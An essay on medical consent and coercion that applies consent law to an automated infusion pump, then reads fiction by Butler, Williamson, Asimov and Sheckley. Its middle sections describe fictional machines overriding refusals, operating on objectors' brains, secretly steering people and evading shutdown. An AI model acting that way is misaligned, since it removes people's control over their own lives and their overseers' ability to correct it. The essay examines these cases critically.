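# Consent and coercion when machines heal or correct people

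## Consent, refusal, capacity and coercion

Consent is permission to do something to a person that would otherwise wrong them. For centuries doctors decided what was good for their patients. Consent became a firm rule of medicine only in the twentieth century, when the patient's permission or refusal came to outrank the doctor's judgment. Someone can get around a refusal by coercion, which means using a threat to make the person agree, or by plain force. These ideas developed for people treating other people, but they now have to cover machines too, because a pump, an implant or a piece of software can detect a problem in someone and act on it before anyone has asked for their consent.

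Suppose a man called Harris is in hospital with a bacterial infection that has spread to his blood. An antibiotic would probably save him, and without it he will probably die within days. A doctor explains this, and Harris refuses the antibiotic. An infusion pump next to his bed is loaded with the drug and connected to a line in his arm. Its software monitors his blood pressure and could start the drip once the pressure falls below a set level, without anyone having to hold him down or even enter the room.

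### What makes consent valid

The drip ordinarily requires Harris's informed consent. Nir Eyal explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* that the term is shorthand for consent by someone who has decision-making capacity, has adequate information and chooses voluntarily. Harris has capacity if he can understand, weigh and communicate this particular decision when he has to make it. The information covers what the drug is for, what it might do to him and what will happen if he goes without it. Courts have used three standards for how much a doctor must tell him: what doctors customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what Harris himself, given his own outlook, would want to know. His choice is voluntary if nobody has threatened or tricked him into it.

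Eyal points out that a patient's refusal of an intervention in the body often stands even when the patient lacks the information or capacity that valid consent would require. So if Harris has misunderstood something, his mistake does not by itself give the hospital permission to start the pump.

### Testing capacity

American clinicians mostly use a four-part test, which Jennifer Hawkins and Louis Charland set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*. Harris must understand the facts and be able to reason with them, comparing the likely results of each option. He must be able to express a choice, which some stroke patients with clear minds cannot do. He must also appreciate his situation, meaning that he believes the facts apply to him. Their example of failing to do so is a confused elderly woman whose surgeons want to amputate her gangrenous feet. She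 can repeat what they have told her but keeps talking about what she will do when her feet have healed.

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* has a slightly different list of abilities: understanding the relevant information, retaining it, using or weighing it, and communicating a decision. An inability counts only if it comes from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, and whoever doubts Harris's capacity has to show that he probably lacks it. The drafters deliberately left out the word "appreciation", but *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* (2021), an analysis of English court judgments, found that appreciation was the most common type of reason in rulings on capacity.

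Neither a diagnosis nor an odd choice is enough to show that a person lacks capacity. A dialysis patient who would rather die than continue treatment may have thought about it very clearly. Doctors used to infer incapacity from the refusal itself, and the modern test is meant to prevent this by looking at how a person decides. The test also applies to one decision at one time, so Harris might lack capacity at midnight, with a high fever, and have it by breakfast.

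Theorists still disagree about whether patients should need more ability to make a decision when the stakes are higher. Some would require more ability of a patient who refuses a safe, life-saving treatment than of one who accepts it, because a mistaken refusal would do much more harm. On that view, Harris could be fit to accept the antibiotic but unfit to refuse it. Critics find this strange. In Hawkins and Charland's example, a cook who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten does not become a worse cook because a place at chef school depends on the next one. The higher standard looks like a way of protecting patients that is presented as a test of their ability, and its defenders more or less accept this.

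The Hastings Center's *Balancing a Patient's Autonomy Against Misinformation*, by the clinical ethicist Daniel Callies, describes Ms. J, a 45-year-old with Covid pneumonia who refused a ventilator. Her doctors gave her an even chance of full recovery with it and almost none without. She had read that ventilators did not work, thought vitamins would help, and did not believe she could die if she left the hospital. The ethics team applied a high bar and judged that she lacked appreciation. Her daughter consented for her, then persuaded her to agree, and Ms. J went home. Commenting on the case, Georgina Campelia and Thomas Cunningham warned that staff can use capacity assessment as a weapon against patients who object. Ms. J's beliefs were common at the time, so if holding them removes capacity, many otherwise ordinary adults would lose the right to refuse treatment.

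A test of the four abilities may also miss some patients who should worry a doctor. Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, describe a severely depressed patient who understands every fact but does not care whether he lives. They propose adding a fifth ability, to hold values and act on them, and would judge it missing only if the impairment is substantial and results from some dysfunction of mind or brain. The second condition is meant to protect people whose values are merely unusual. These judgments are hard to express as a number, though later programs do try to score a refusal.

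### Why an unwise refusal binds

Suppose Harris passes every test of capacity. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, nobody may regard him as unable to decide merely because his decision is unwise, and in many countries a doctor who treated him without consent would risk a claim for battery. It is fair to ask why his decision should prevail, since he has no medical training and Plato thought the sick should submit to physicians as citizens should to those fit to govern.

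One reason to require consent is that patients know and care about their own good more than doctors do. That is often true, but it cannot be the only reason, since some refusals look like mistakes to everyone, including the patient a week later. A second reason is autonomy, a person's control over his own life. This explains why doctors do not transfuse a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood on religious grounds. They are respecting his right to make a momentous choice, whatever the effect on his health. A third reason concerns the body. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whom Eyal quotes, observed that he could move out of a house his architect had botched but not out of his body.

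The pump affects some of these answers more than others. Eyal mentions a puzzle from the bioethicist Dan Brock about a magic wand that would cure an unwilling patient without cutting the skin. Harris's pump is close to that wand because the line is already in his arm. This somewhat weakens an objection based on touching and cutting, but not one based on his authority over the decision.

As an exception, doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency if they cannot discover his wishes, on the presumption that he would agree. Harris's doctors know his wishes, so this exception would not cover a pump that activated only after he fainted. But in English law, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* makes a refusal of life-sustaining treatment binding after a patient loses capacity only if a signed and witnessed document states that the refusal applies even if his life is at risk. Harris has only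 refused aloud, so his words would count as evidence, but someone else would decide.

Incapacity is a broader exception. If Harris lacks capacity, others decide for him. Under the Act, they must act in his best interests, consider his past and present wishes, and look for a less restrictive option. They may restrain him only to prevent harm to him, and only in proportion to that harm. Forced treatment can still be a poor idea, because a patient who fights it may not benefit and may avoid doctors afterwards.

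Danger to other people can justify measures such as isolation during an epidemic, but Harris's infection threatens only Harris. Mental health law is another exception. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* leaves some psychiatric treatment to the Mental Health Act, which lets doctors treat certain patients for mental disorder without their consent. That might cover a drug for psychosis, but it would not cover an antibiotic for blood poisoning.

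### Four ways to get past a "no"

If the doctor sits down again, answers Harris's questions and asks Harris's sister to plead with him, that is persuasion. It appeals to his reasoning, and he can still refuse.

A nurse who gets a patient to agree to a drip by falsely saying the bag contains only salt water is manipulating him. Manipulation means getting agreement by deceit or by influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. Lies plainly invalidate consent, but milder cases are harder to judge. Eyal leaves open, for example, how far a doctor may go in placing hopeful news at both the start and the end of a prognosis.

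Suppose the hospital threatens to withdraw Harris's pain relief unless he accepts the antibiotic. This is coercion, a threat that leaves him no acceptable alternative. The infection also leaves him no acceptable alternative, but it does not coerce him. If it did, nobody with a fatal illness could validly consent to an unpleasant cure. Coercion depends on whether the person making the proposal has taken options away, and philosophers have argued since 1969 about how to tell when that has happened. A patient may also fear that the staff will neglect him if he refuses, even if nobody has said so. If the fear is well founded, medical ethicists usually treat his consent as invalid.

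In the last version, the pump just starts. This is compulsion, which needs no agreement. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023), a formal account of how AI systems help and wrong people, counts force as a kind of coercion, but compulsion and coercion are worth distinguishing because machines change them differently. Staff used to have to hold a patient down or strap him in place, and they saw it if he struggled. A silent infusion is still compulsion, even though the patient no longer struggles.

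### Mill's bridge

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic case against compelling people for their own good. Its harm principle holds that society may use power over a member against his will only to prevent harm to others. Mill wrote, "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." A person's own good is a reason to argue with him or beg him, but not to force him or punish him for refusing, so the principle excludes both coercion and compulsion.

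He meant this only for adults in possession of their faculties. He excluded children and also what he called backward societies, for which he thought despotism legitimate so long as it improved them. Few readers would defend the second exclusion today, and it shows how far those who choose for others can stretch the category of people not yet fit to choose.

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill describes a man about to step onto a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe, with no time to warn him. Mill argues that the official may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. Mill limits this to cases where the harm is certain. If there is only a risk of harm, the man alone can judge whether the crossing is worth it, and others should warn him and let him go,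 unless he is a child, delirious or too distracted to think.

Harris is in danger, but harm is not certain. He has been warned, and there are still days left to warn him again. The answer is different if he is delirious.

The weak point in this defence is that Mill based it on usefulness rather than on an abstract right. A person's voluntary choice is evidence, usually the best available, of what is good for him. Eyal imagines patients who refuse treatments that reliable algorithms predict they will be glad to have had. If such predictions became better evidence than the patient's own choice, this part of the argument would favour the pump. They would not count against the Jehovah's Witness's refusal, because he is not trying to maximise his later gladness.

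### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism is interference with people for their own good. It is soft when their choice is not fully voluntary, because they are confused, mistaken or under pressure, and hard when it is fully voluntary. Turning back the man at the bridge is soft paternalism, while running the pump on a lucid, well-informed Harris would be hard. Of the two kinds, the harm principle forbids only the hard one. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended soft paternalism, arguing that the state may prevent self-harming conduct that is substantially nonvoluntary.

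London and Heidari give conditions under which interfering with a competent adult is justified. In their example, a man deep in conversation boards the downtown train when he wants to go uptown, and his friend pulls him off. The friend knows what the man would choose by his own values. The man is unaware of a fact that would change his mind, there is no time to tell him, and a tug on the arm is less of a burden to him than a ride on the wrong train. Stopping the whole train would have been disproportionate.

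Harris fails at least two of these conditions, since he knows the facts and there is time to talk. Suppose instead that he is minutes from collapse and refuses only because he wrongly thinks the bag contains penicillin, to which he is allergic. All the conditions now seem to hold. Yet Eyal reports that medical practice still forbids strapping a similar patient to the bed when he refuses urgent, safe surgery because of a simple misunderstanding. Either the practice is too strict, or a refusal about one's own body carries weight even when it is misinformed. One good argument for the practice is that outsiders are often wrong about what someone would have wanted. London and Heidari expect such errors to be common, and conclude that designers should keep paternalism to a minimum.

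### Advance consent

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. When he does, they tighten the ropes, overriding his refusal on the authority of his own earlier order.

Harris could have done something similar by telling his doctor last year that fevers make him suspicious of everyone and that he would want antibiotics whatever he said at the time. English law would not make this request binding, because binding advance decisions under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* can only refuse treatment. The request is evidence of his best interests if he has lost capacity, but his present refusal overrides it if he still has capacity. This rule fits Ulysses poorly, because the song alters what he wants, and he might well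 pass a test of understanding and reasoning while he strains at the ropes.

Mill thought that no one could validly sell himself into slavery, because he would give up all future use of the freedom that justified letting him choose. Ulysses gives up his freedom only for an afternoon. London and Heidari rely on much the same difference when they approve of software that a person installs before drinking, which blocks his emails if he cannot solve simple maths problems. He sets it up himself to guard against a lapse he can foresee, and the restriction is narrow and brief. But Eyal suggests that people may be unable to sign away the right to withdraw consent to a bodily intrusion.

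### Four questions for a machine

An automated intervention is an action on a person's body, mind or circumstances that a system starts by itself after detecting a condition. Harris's pump would perform one, and the email blocker performs a minor one. Any such intervention raises four questions.

1. Whose good does it serve? The pump might run for Harris's sake, or because the hospital wants the bed. London and Heidari call interference for the person's own benefit paternalism and interference for someone else's material gain exploitation, and a justification for the first is no use for the second.

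2. Does it act on the body, the mind or the surroundings? Governments redesign roads and ban smoking in bars without asking each citizen, while an injection normally needs the patient's agreement. An intervention in the mind has a further difficulty, since it may alter the values by which the person would judge it.

3. Can the person stop it? If Harris can reach the off switch, his refusal keeps some force after the drip has started. If he cannot, it matters a good deal whether he agreed to that beforehand and when the ropes come off.

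4. Who answers for it? The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* shields a carer who takes reasonable steps to establish whether a patient lacks capacity, and who reasonably believes that he does and that the treatment is in his best interests. A pump has no beliefs. Someone chose the blood pressure at which it starts, possibly months earlier and in another building, and that person has never met Harris.

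## 1872 to 1956: stories of machines and doctors that do not accept refusal

Novelists described cures that nobody could refuse long before engineers could build a pump like Harris's. Six works of fiction from these years each begin with a healer or protector whose orders sound sensible, then show what happens to people who object. Such stories can expose a gap in an instruction, and readers can check for themselves whether the gap is there. But they cannot show how real machines will behave, because an author can make a machine do anything.

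### Erewhon's straighteners

In *Current Opinions*, a chapter of Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), an English traveller describes a country that punishes illness and treats crime as a disease. Anyone who falls ill before the age of seventy is tried by a jury. Serious disease brings a heavy sentence, while a person over sixty-five with failing eyesight may receive only a fine. When a man forges a cheque, his friends visit to ask about his symptoms. He goes to hospital at public expense or, if he can afford it, sends for a "straightener", a specialist in curing bad conduct.

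In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), the traveller's host, Mr. Nosnibor, has swindled a widow out of all her property. A straightener, who treats immorality as a doctor treats disease, asks whether Nosnibor's parents were morally healthy. He then prescribes a fine of twice the sum taken, six months on bread and milk, and a severe flogging every month for a year. None of the fine goes to the widow. Nosnibor takes his eleventh flogging on the day the traveller arrives, and he is quite sure the treatment does him good.

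It is harder to say whether Nosnibor consents to the treatment. The traveller has never heard of a reasonable Erewhonian refusing a straightener, any more than a reasonable Englishman would refuse a necessary operation. But he adds that if Nosnibor disobeyed, he would legally have to go to a hospital, where he would be much worse off. Nobody ever has to enforce this law, perhaps because everyone agrees with the treatment or because the threat deters them from refusing it, and Nosnibor may obey for both reasons.

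Butler explains the sincere part by saying that people will put up with great pain if nobody despises them for needing treatment and they believe the doctor wants to help. They would hate one flogging given as a punishment more than an amputation by a kindly surgeon. This is plausible, and it makes medical language a good way to get people to accept what they would otherwise fight. For that reason, C. S. Lewis later borrowed the word "straighteners" to attack the treatment of criminals as patients.

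The sick in Erewhon lie about their illnesses because they can expect only punishment. A lady says that her husband has stolen a pair of socks, and everyone politely takes this to mean that he is slightly unwell. When a woman tells her straightener that illness may be causing her bad temper, the straightener tells her to resist it, and she promises in tears never to be ill again. Nosnibor's eyes have turned yellow, but his straightener takes care not to notice. Butler swaps the usual treatment of crime and illness, which shows that a society chooses what to count as sickness. In Erewhon, a wrong standard of health exposes people to treatment they do not need and leads them to hide the illnesses they have.

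### The humanoids arrive

In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (*Astounding Science Fiction*, July 1947), Underhill sells clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. One afternoon he finds that a rival firm, the Humanoid Institute, has put up a showroom on a vacant block. Its robots are small, black and graceful, and a single mechanical brain on the distant planet Wing IV controls them all. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm".

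At first the humanoids ask for consent, offering every household a free trial and inviting people to sign over their property in return for permanent service. When Underhill says he will not give up his business, the humanoid at his desk answers, "You have no choice, really." His wife, Aurora, accepts the trial while he is out, and the humanoid will not leave unless she requests it. The bank stops lending to him, humanoids take over as bank clerks, and others assist the judges and lawyers in his bankruptcy case. They tell him that signing over his property voluntarily would make things easier. He refuses, and a bulldozer knocks down his office anyway.

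Then the humanoids remove dangers from Underhill's home. They take away the doorknobs, since people no longer need to open doors. He cannot work his bathroom taps because somebody might drown himself, and he cannot open a window because somebody might fall. They also take his tools and his son's darts. When he asks bitterly whether he may have wooden blocks, the humanoid explains that wood is dangerously hard and makes splinters, and offers him plastic ones.

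The humanoids take away Aurora's stove, kitchen knives, sewing needles and use of the car. They confiscate her novels, which are about unhappy people in dangerous situations, and finally her sweets, because even slight overweight shortens life. The boy loses his football and skates, runs away, and is soon back in school with a humanoid escort. The daughter gives up her violin voluntarily, because she will never play as well as her new humanoid teachers.

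On other planets the humanoids have gone further. They ration alcohol, supervise sex, keep anything lethal away from people who might kill themselves, and forbid science because laboratories can produce dangerous things.

Most of the safety reasons the humanoids give are true. Splinters do hurt, and people do fall out of windows. But the humanoids weigh nothing against these facts. A doctor could warn Aurora about sweets, and she could still choose to eat them. Under the Prime Directive, her preference counts for nothing against a risk, so the humanoids act on every risk, however small.

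The directive in Williamson's story tells robots to obey people, but protecting them comes first, so the duty to obey does not let people refuse protection. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* compares the directive with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot to prevent harm to humans, to obey them unless that would conflict with preventing harm, and to preserve itself unless that would conflict with either duty. The essay finds the same basic points in Williamson's shorter version. Under either set of rules, a robot will take a man's hat when he tells it to, but it will stop obeying when he wants to take a risk, which is when his refusal matters most.

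### Surgery for the unhappy

Underhill's lodger, a sick old man called Sledge, turns out to have designed the humanoids. A war fought with weapons based on his discovery had ruined his planet, and politicians and soldiers wanted his robots for the next war. He therefore built the central brain to resist all human interference.

A man got into Sledge's office and tried to shoot him. The humanoids rushed the man to an operating room. When Sledge next saw him, he had a silly grin, knew his own name, remembered nothing of the attack, and whispered that he liked the humanoids because they made men happy. Sledge learned that many others had needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis to be happy under the Prime Directive. *Dimension X*, Tangent Online's review of a radio version, calls the operation a lobotomy. Williamson had a real procedure to draw on. American surgeons were lobotomising psychiatric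 patients in the 1940s, and the Portuguese neurologist who introduced the procedure won a Nobel Prize in 1949.

Sledge had exempted himself, so the humanoids could not touch him, enter his rooms or interfere with him unless he asked. This is about as strong a right of refusal as an engineer could build. But when he tried to change the Prime Directive, they overpowered him and sent him away. The exemption ranks below the directive, so it protects him except when he tries to change the machines.

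In Two Rivers, Sledge and Underhill secretly build a weapon to destroy Wing IV, but it fails. The humanoids have known about it all along and let the two men finish it because they wanted the technology. Sledge collapses, and the humanoid beside him does nothing, because his exemption forbids it to help. Struggling for breath, he says that he needs help and is giving up the exemption. When the humanoid asks whether he accepts its total service, he whispers, "I do."

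Sledge's consent meets the usual conditions for validity very poorly. He can barely speak, let alone weigh a decision, and nobody tells him what total service includes. The fact that he is dying does not in itself make his consent involuntary, any more than Harris's infection would. The plainest defect is that the humanoids exceed the scope of his consent by operating on his brain, when he has asked for help because he cannot breathe.

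The next day Underhill finds Sledge in hospital, pink and cheerful, with bandages on the back of his head. A humanoid explains that a benign tumour had given Sledge hallucinations, that he had believed he created the humanoids, and that he had suffered from "an irrational belief that he did not like the Prime Directive". The humanoids have treated his objection as a symptom and removed it, and Sledge now thinks that whoever designed them did something wonderful.

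On the way home Underhill tells his humanoid driver that he is perfectly happy and will not need an operation. Nobody has threatened him, but he has just seen what happens to people who are not happy. Like Butler's invalids, he is pretending to be well.

According to Wikipedia's article *With Folded Hands*, Williamson wrote the story soon after Hiroshima, out of a worry that technology made with the best intentions might have disastrous results in the long run. In a 1991 interview he traced its emotional force to his early childhood on an isolated ranch, where his family protected him from every hazard and he felt trapped by people he loved too much to hate. His childhood fits the story better than the bomb does, because the humanoids are attentive and patient, and Underhill finds it hard to say what they have done wrong until it is too late to object.

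### Can a patient consent afterwards?

If Sledge said a week after the operation that he approved of it, and meant it, some would argue that this made up for the consent he never gave.

A patient's later approval cannot be consent in the ordinary sense, because permission has to come before the act, but it can be evidence. If patients treated against their will usually agreed afterwards that their doctors had been right, that would be some reason to trust the doctors' judgment. But approval is evidence only if the patient might have disapproved. Let G mean that the treatment was good for the patient by the values he held before it, and let A mean that he approves of it later. His approval supports G to the extent that the ratio P(A | G) / P(A | not G) is greater than 1. An operation that makes every patient approve sets both probabilities at 1, so the ratio is also 1 and his approval is no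 evidence for G.

This is also a problem for an argument in favour of Harris's pump, that a reliable enough prediction of later gladness could outweigh his refusal. The humanoids can predict later gladness with near certainty because they cause it.

Sledge cannot approve of his operation, even in retrospect, because he does not know what happened. He has lost the memory of his life's work and his reasons for regretting it, and his nurse has lied to him about the operation. A defender of the humanoids could answer that many good treatments alter the person who judges them. A drug for severe depression may change how a patient feels about having taken it, and few people would dismiss his thanks for that reason. But that patient usually remembers refusing the drug and why he refused, can find out what it does, and can still say that the doctors were wrong.

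Williamson's sequel, *The Humanoids* (1949), makes the question harder because its hero, Forester, fights the humanoids but ends up grateful to them. Kirkus Reviews calls the novel more hopeful than the original story. A reader reviewing it at Worlds Without End finds two possible endings: Forester realises that his hatred was a delusion, or the humanoids have wiped his mind in a fifty-year procedure.

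Forester is better placed than Sledge, since he can look back on his hatred and reject it. But he would say the same things under either reading, so nothing he says can settle which is true. Better evidence would have to come from a source other than Forester, such as people the humanoids have never treated who can examine what was done to him. Even if he turned out to be right about the humanoids, he would have reached that opinion through a treatment he had refused.

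### Steering people without telling them

In Isaac Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), four computers called the Machines plan the world economy, and war and unemployment have disappeared. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, worries about small errors, such as too much steel in one place and a canal behind schedule in another. He suspects the Society for Humanity, a movement opposed to the Machines, of disobeying their instructions, and he wants to outlaw it.

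In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the Machines that run the world economy appear to be making errors, and World Co-ordinator Stephen Byerley wants to outlaw the Society for Humanity, whose members he suspects of disobeying the Machines' instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him not to bother, because the Machines already allow for disobedience in their answers. She thinks the errors are deliberate and are meant to remove a few Society members from their positions, with as little harm as possible, because the Machines have calculated that the movement endangers mankind. The Machines have extended the First Law to humanity as a whole, which permits small injuries to some people for the good of everyone. She also thinks they will not explain themselves because the truth would hurt human pride.

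Asimov's Machines manipulate people, while the humanoids mostly rely on compulsion. Underhill knows what he is refusing, but most people in Asimov's world never get the chance to refuse, because they do not know that the Machines are steering them. When the Society's members do refuse, the Machines include this in their next calculation.

Calvin makes the serious counterargument that mankind never controlled its own future and was always at the mercy of economic forces and war. If so, the Machines have replaced something worse, which nobody had consented to either. But the Machines pick out their critics and arrange for them to lose their jobs, which markets do not do. Calvin's explanation also depends on her confidence that the Machines cannot make mistakes. If they had misjudged what was good for humanity, they would have the same reason to keep quiet, and Byerley would have no way to find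 out.

### Watchbirds and the meaning of murder

Robert Sheckley's *Watchbird* (1953) starts from a much better case for ignoring someone's wishes. Watchbirds are flying machines that detect the brain waves and glandular changes of a person about to commit murder, then stop him with an electric shock. They protect other people, so even Mill's harm principle would let them act against the would-be murderer's will. They also cut violent crime by half, and then by half again.

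Some murderers do not give off the usual signals, so birds that could not learn would stop only an estimated 70 per cent of murders. The manufacturers therefore add circuits that let each bird look for new signs of murder and send what it finds to all the others. The birds start with a definition of murder as violence by one living organism that damages another or stops it functioning.

The birds' first new target is a hired killer who feels nothing when he aims his gun, and they judge him correctly. Their next is a slaughterhouse worker. After that they stop an execution, knock a farmer off his wagon for whipping a horse, and keep hunters and fishermen from their prey. When an old man with a weak heart is about to swat a fly, a bird gives him a mild shock that kills him. After one company switches off about a quarter of its birds, the others classify themselves as living organisms and stop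 coming in for repairs. Soon nobody can safely turn off a car or plough a field. The birds do nothing about the resulting famine because they respond only to acts, and letting people starve is an omission.

Halfway through the story, a bird drives a surgeon away from the operating table and the patient dies. The surgeon was committing violence against a living organism, as the birds define it. A surgeon and an attacker with a knife may make the same cut, and much of the moral difference is that the surgeon's patient has agreed to it. The birds' definition does not mention consent, and a machine that cannot recognise consent will do as much harm as one that ignores refusal.

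Some of the additions are less absurd than they look. Gelsen, one of the manufacturers, hears about the slaughterhouse and says he never liked that business himself, and opponents of capital punishment might be glad to have a bird stop an execution. But no person decides on any of these additions. Each follows from the one before, and every bird in the country has the new definition before anybody has looked at it.

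Gelsen's engineer thinks they need only tell the birds that some things resemble murder without being murder. Gelsen replies that they would first have to know exactly what murder is and why, and that if they knew this, they would not need watchbirds. He is half right. Writing down all the exceptions would be very hard, but people who know what murder is can still commit it, which is why courts that understand the law still need the police.

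The manufacturers gave the birds no central control, and each bird has to return to the factory to be turned off. When the birds stay away, Gelsen proposes letting them wear out, which would take six months to a year. The others refuse because people are already going hungry, and they build armoured machines called Hawks to hunt the birds down. To save time, they leave out restricting circuits. In the last lines, a Hawk discovers that there are other living things to kill.

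### The right machine for a Martian

Sheckley published *Bad Medicine* in the July 1956 issue of *Galaxy Science Fiction* under the pseudonym Finn O'Donnevan. This time the patient wants treatment. Elwood Caswell, a New York bus conductor in 2103, has an urge to murder his friend Magnessen and is sometimes sane enough to know that he should not. He rushes into a shop and buys a therapy machine called a Regenerator, but the clerk mistakenly sells him the display model, which was built for Martians.

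Martians have no homicidal tendencies, so the machine has no concept of murder. When Caswell says he thought he was homicidal, it rejects the word as nonsense. It diagnoses a Martian disorder called "feem desire" and asks about his *goricae*, the tree that nourished him as a child. Caswell says no tree nourished him, which the machine calls blockage and repression. He guesses wildly at what a *goricae* might be, suggesting a salt tablet and a small screwdriver among other things, and the machine finds his guesses meaningful.

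Nothing Caswell can say will count against the diagnosis. Sledge's nurse also discounted objections when it listed his dislike of the Prime Directive among his hallucinations, as did the doctors who once took a refusal of treatment as proof of incapacity. The machine cannot turn Caswell away as unsuitable either. An investigator from the manufacturer, General Motors, explains that it must treat any psychosis it finds, and by Martian standards Caswell is psychotic whatever is wrong with him. If Caswell accepts the treatment, the investigator expects it to convince him that he is a sane Martian.

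Caswell has agreed to treatment without knowing what it really is, much as Alex does in Anthony Burgess's *A Clockwork Orange*. But unlike the other characters, he can end a session whenever he likes, according to the instructions. After nearly four hours he pulls off the headband. The machine advises against it but does not stop him.

The off switch lets Caswell end the session, but it does not protect his friend Magnessen, because Caswell still has a revolver and has not been treated for wanting to use it. He sets out to kill Magnessen, stops at the door, goes back to the couch and puts the headband on again. He tells the machine that he thinks he does remember his *goricae*, and the treatment resumes. The switch protects Caswell only while he trusts his own judgment over the machine's. Early in the session he reminds himself that he has no right to criticise a machine that knows its business,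 much as the Erewhonians take comfort from their straighteners' long names for things.

The shop also sells an Alcoholic Reliever with a dial that the customer can set to total abstinence or to light, social, moderate or heavy drinking. It is the only machine in these stories that lets the patient decide how much of a cure he wants, though Sheckley means it as a joke about salesmanship.

### Are the machines too stupid to be believed?

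Near the end of *Watchbird*, a policeman remarks that machines are stupid. *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley*, a short review, likewise blames the catastrophe on a mixture of learning and "absolute literal-mindedness". A reader may feel that the authors are cheating, because robots that can add a second storey to a house without waking the family, and teach the violin better than any human, should be able to understand that people like sweets and want to keep their memories. Progress in AI has strengthened this objection, since current language models can explain why surgery is not assault and why a car is not alive.

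This most weakens the point about the spreading definition. A modern watchbird would probably leave the old man and his fly alone. But it might still protect animals in the slaughterhouse, and it would have a respectable argument for doing so, since many thoughtful people believe that killing animals for food is wrong. Its owners would then have a policy on meat that nobody had voted for. The remaining fault is that the definition can change without review, and a clever machine can make such a change as easily as a stupid one.

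A more intelligent healer could still apply the wrong standard of health. A smarter Regenerator would detect that its patient came from Earth. But the straighteners of Erewhon are human beings with long training, and they still flog people to cure them. Deciding whether bad temper or dislike of the authorities is an illness requires a judgment about how people should live, and a healer who knows every fact about the body can still get that judgment wrong.

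The objection hardly applies to the humanoids' unlimited goal, because Williamson never makes them ignorant of what people want. They tell Underhill that others have protested, "but only at first", and they understand his wishes well enough to know which ones they would have to remove. A machine can know exactly what a person values and give it no weight, if its goal is to keep him safe and contented. A designer clever enough to build the humanoids could still give them a bad goal. Sledge was ill, alone and disgusted with humanity when he built them, and nobody checked his work.

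However intelligent a machine is, a designer who might have made a mistake needs a way to stop it and correct the mistake. Sledge had a good reason for leaving one out, since he had met the people who wanted to turn his robots into weapons. A watchbird that anyone could switch off would likewise be no use against a murderer. But making a machine impossible to switch off or alter also prevents a designer who has changed his mind from correcting it. Giving everyone a switch would let murderers use it too, so somebody has to decide who may have one and whether that includes the patient. Sledge's exemption let him refuse the humanoids' help only as long as he left the machine itself alone.

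## 1949 to 1968: the case against curing people against their will

In the 1940s many British reformers thought that the courts should cure criminals instead of punishing them. C. S. Lewis, an Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer, attacked this idea in *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* (1949). He believed that an offender who becomes a patient loses protections that he had as a criminal. Lewis published the essay in an Australian quarterly because, he told its readers, he could get no hearing for it in England.

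Lewis attacked the theory that punishing people because they deserve it is mere revenge, and that the only good reasons to punish are to deter others and to reform the criminal. If crime is also a kind of illness, reforming the criminal means treating him. Lewis wanted to go back to retribution, the view that a punishment is just only if the offender deserves it. He argued for this mainly in the interests of the offender.

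### Five steps against compulsory cure

Lewis first points out that a cure for crime would be as compulsory as a prison sentence. If psychotherapy could cure stealing, the state would force thieves to have it, since otherwise they would go on stealing. Officials would take a man from his home and keep him until they had altered his personality, whether they called this punishment or healing. This is hard to dispute, because even if a court let the thief choose between therapy and prison, he might well want to refuse both.

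Lewis's second step concerns desert, meaning what a person deserves for what he has done. If stealing a bicycle deserves a month in prison, the state has no right to hold the thief for a second month. A cure has no such limit, because the doctors continue until it works. Lewis concludes that only desert connects punishment with justice, and that it makes no sense to speak of a "just cure". But surgeons could probably stop a man from stealing bicycles by removing enough of his brain, and most people would call that unjust even if it worked. So a cure can be unjust for reasons other than desert. Lewis is still right that the aim of curing people sets no limit on treatment, and anyone who adopts that aim has to find a limit elsewhere.

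Third, experts would replace judges. In eighteenth-century England, juries who thought a penalty too harsh refused to convict, and reform eventually followed. They could do this because anyone may have an opinion on what a thief deserves. Whether a treatment works is a technical question, and Lewis expects the experts to answer their critics with statistics. But statistics cannot show that a man ought to be cured of something, or what side effects would be worth it. The danger is that the public would wrongly think it had no right to object, when these remain moral questions even if a psychiatrist answers them.

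Lewis wrote the essay after reading a letter in a left-wing weekly. The letter writer wanted the law to treat a certain sin as a disease instead of a crime, and complained that prisons released such offenders at the end of their terms, when they would probably relapse. Lewis bases the fourth step of his argument on this complaint. The state would keep an offender until he was cured, and only the experts, whom Lewis calls "official straighteners", could decide when that was. An offender could therefore get out either by recovering or by learning to fake recovery.

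In *C. S. Lewis and the Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*, a history of the debate, Babbage finds evidence for this in California, where prisons introduced group therapy and similar programmes in the early 1950s. Over the next two decades, the median time prisoners served before a first release rose from twenty months to thirty-six, twice the national average. Lewis had predicted that prisoners would fake their response to treatment, and a Quaker working party reported in 1971 that convicts saw it as a humiliating game, which they played to satisfy the parole board. It also reported that those who refused to play stayed in longer. The increase in time served may have had other causes, such as a change in the kinds of offender the courts imprisoned.

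What happened next in California is awkward for his argument, because it shows that basing sentences on desert gives them an end but doesn't stop the public from lengthening them. In 1977 the state replaced most of its open-ended sentences with fixed ones and declared that the purpose of prison was punishment. By 2000 its prisons held about 160,000 people, up from about 20,000, partly because voters and legislators had come to think that offenders deserved longer terms.

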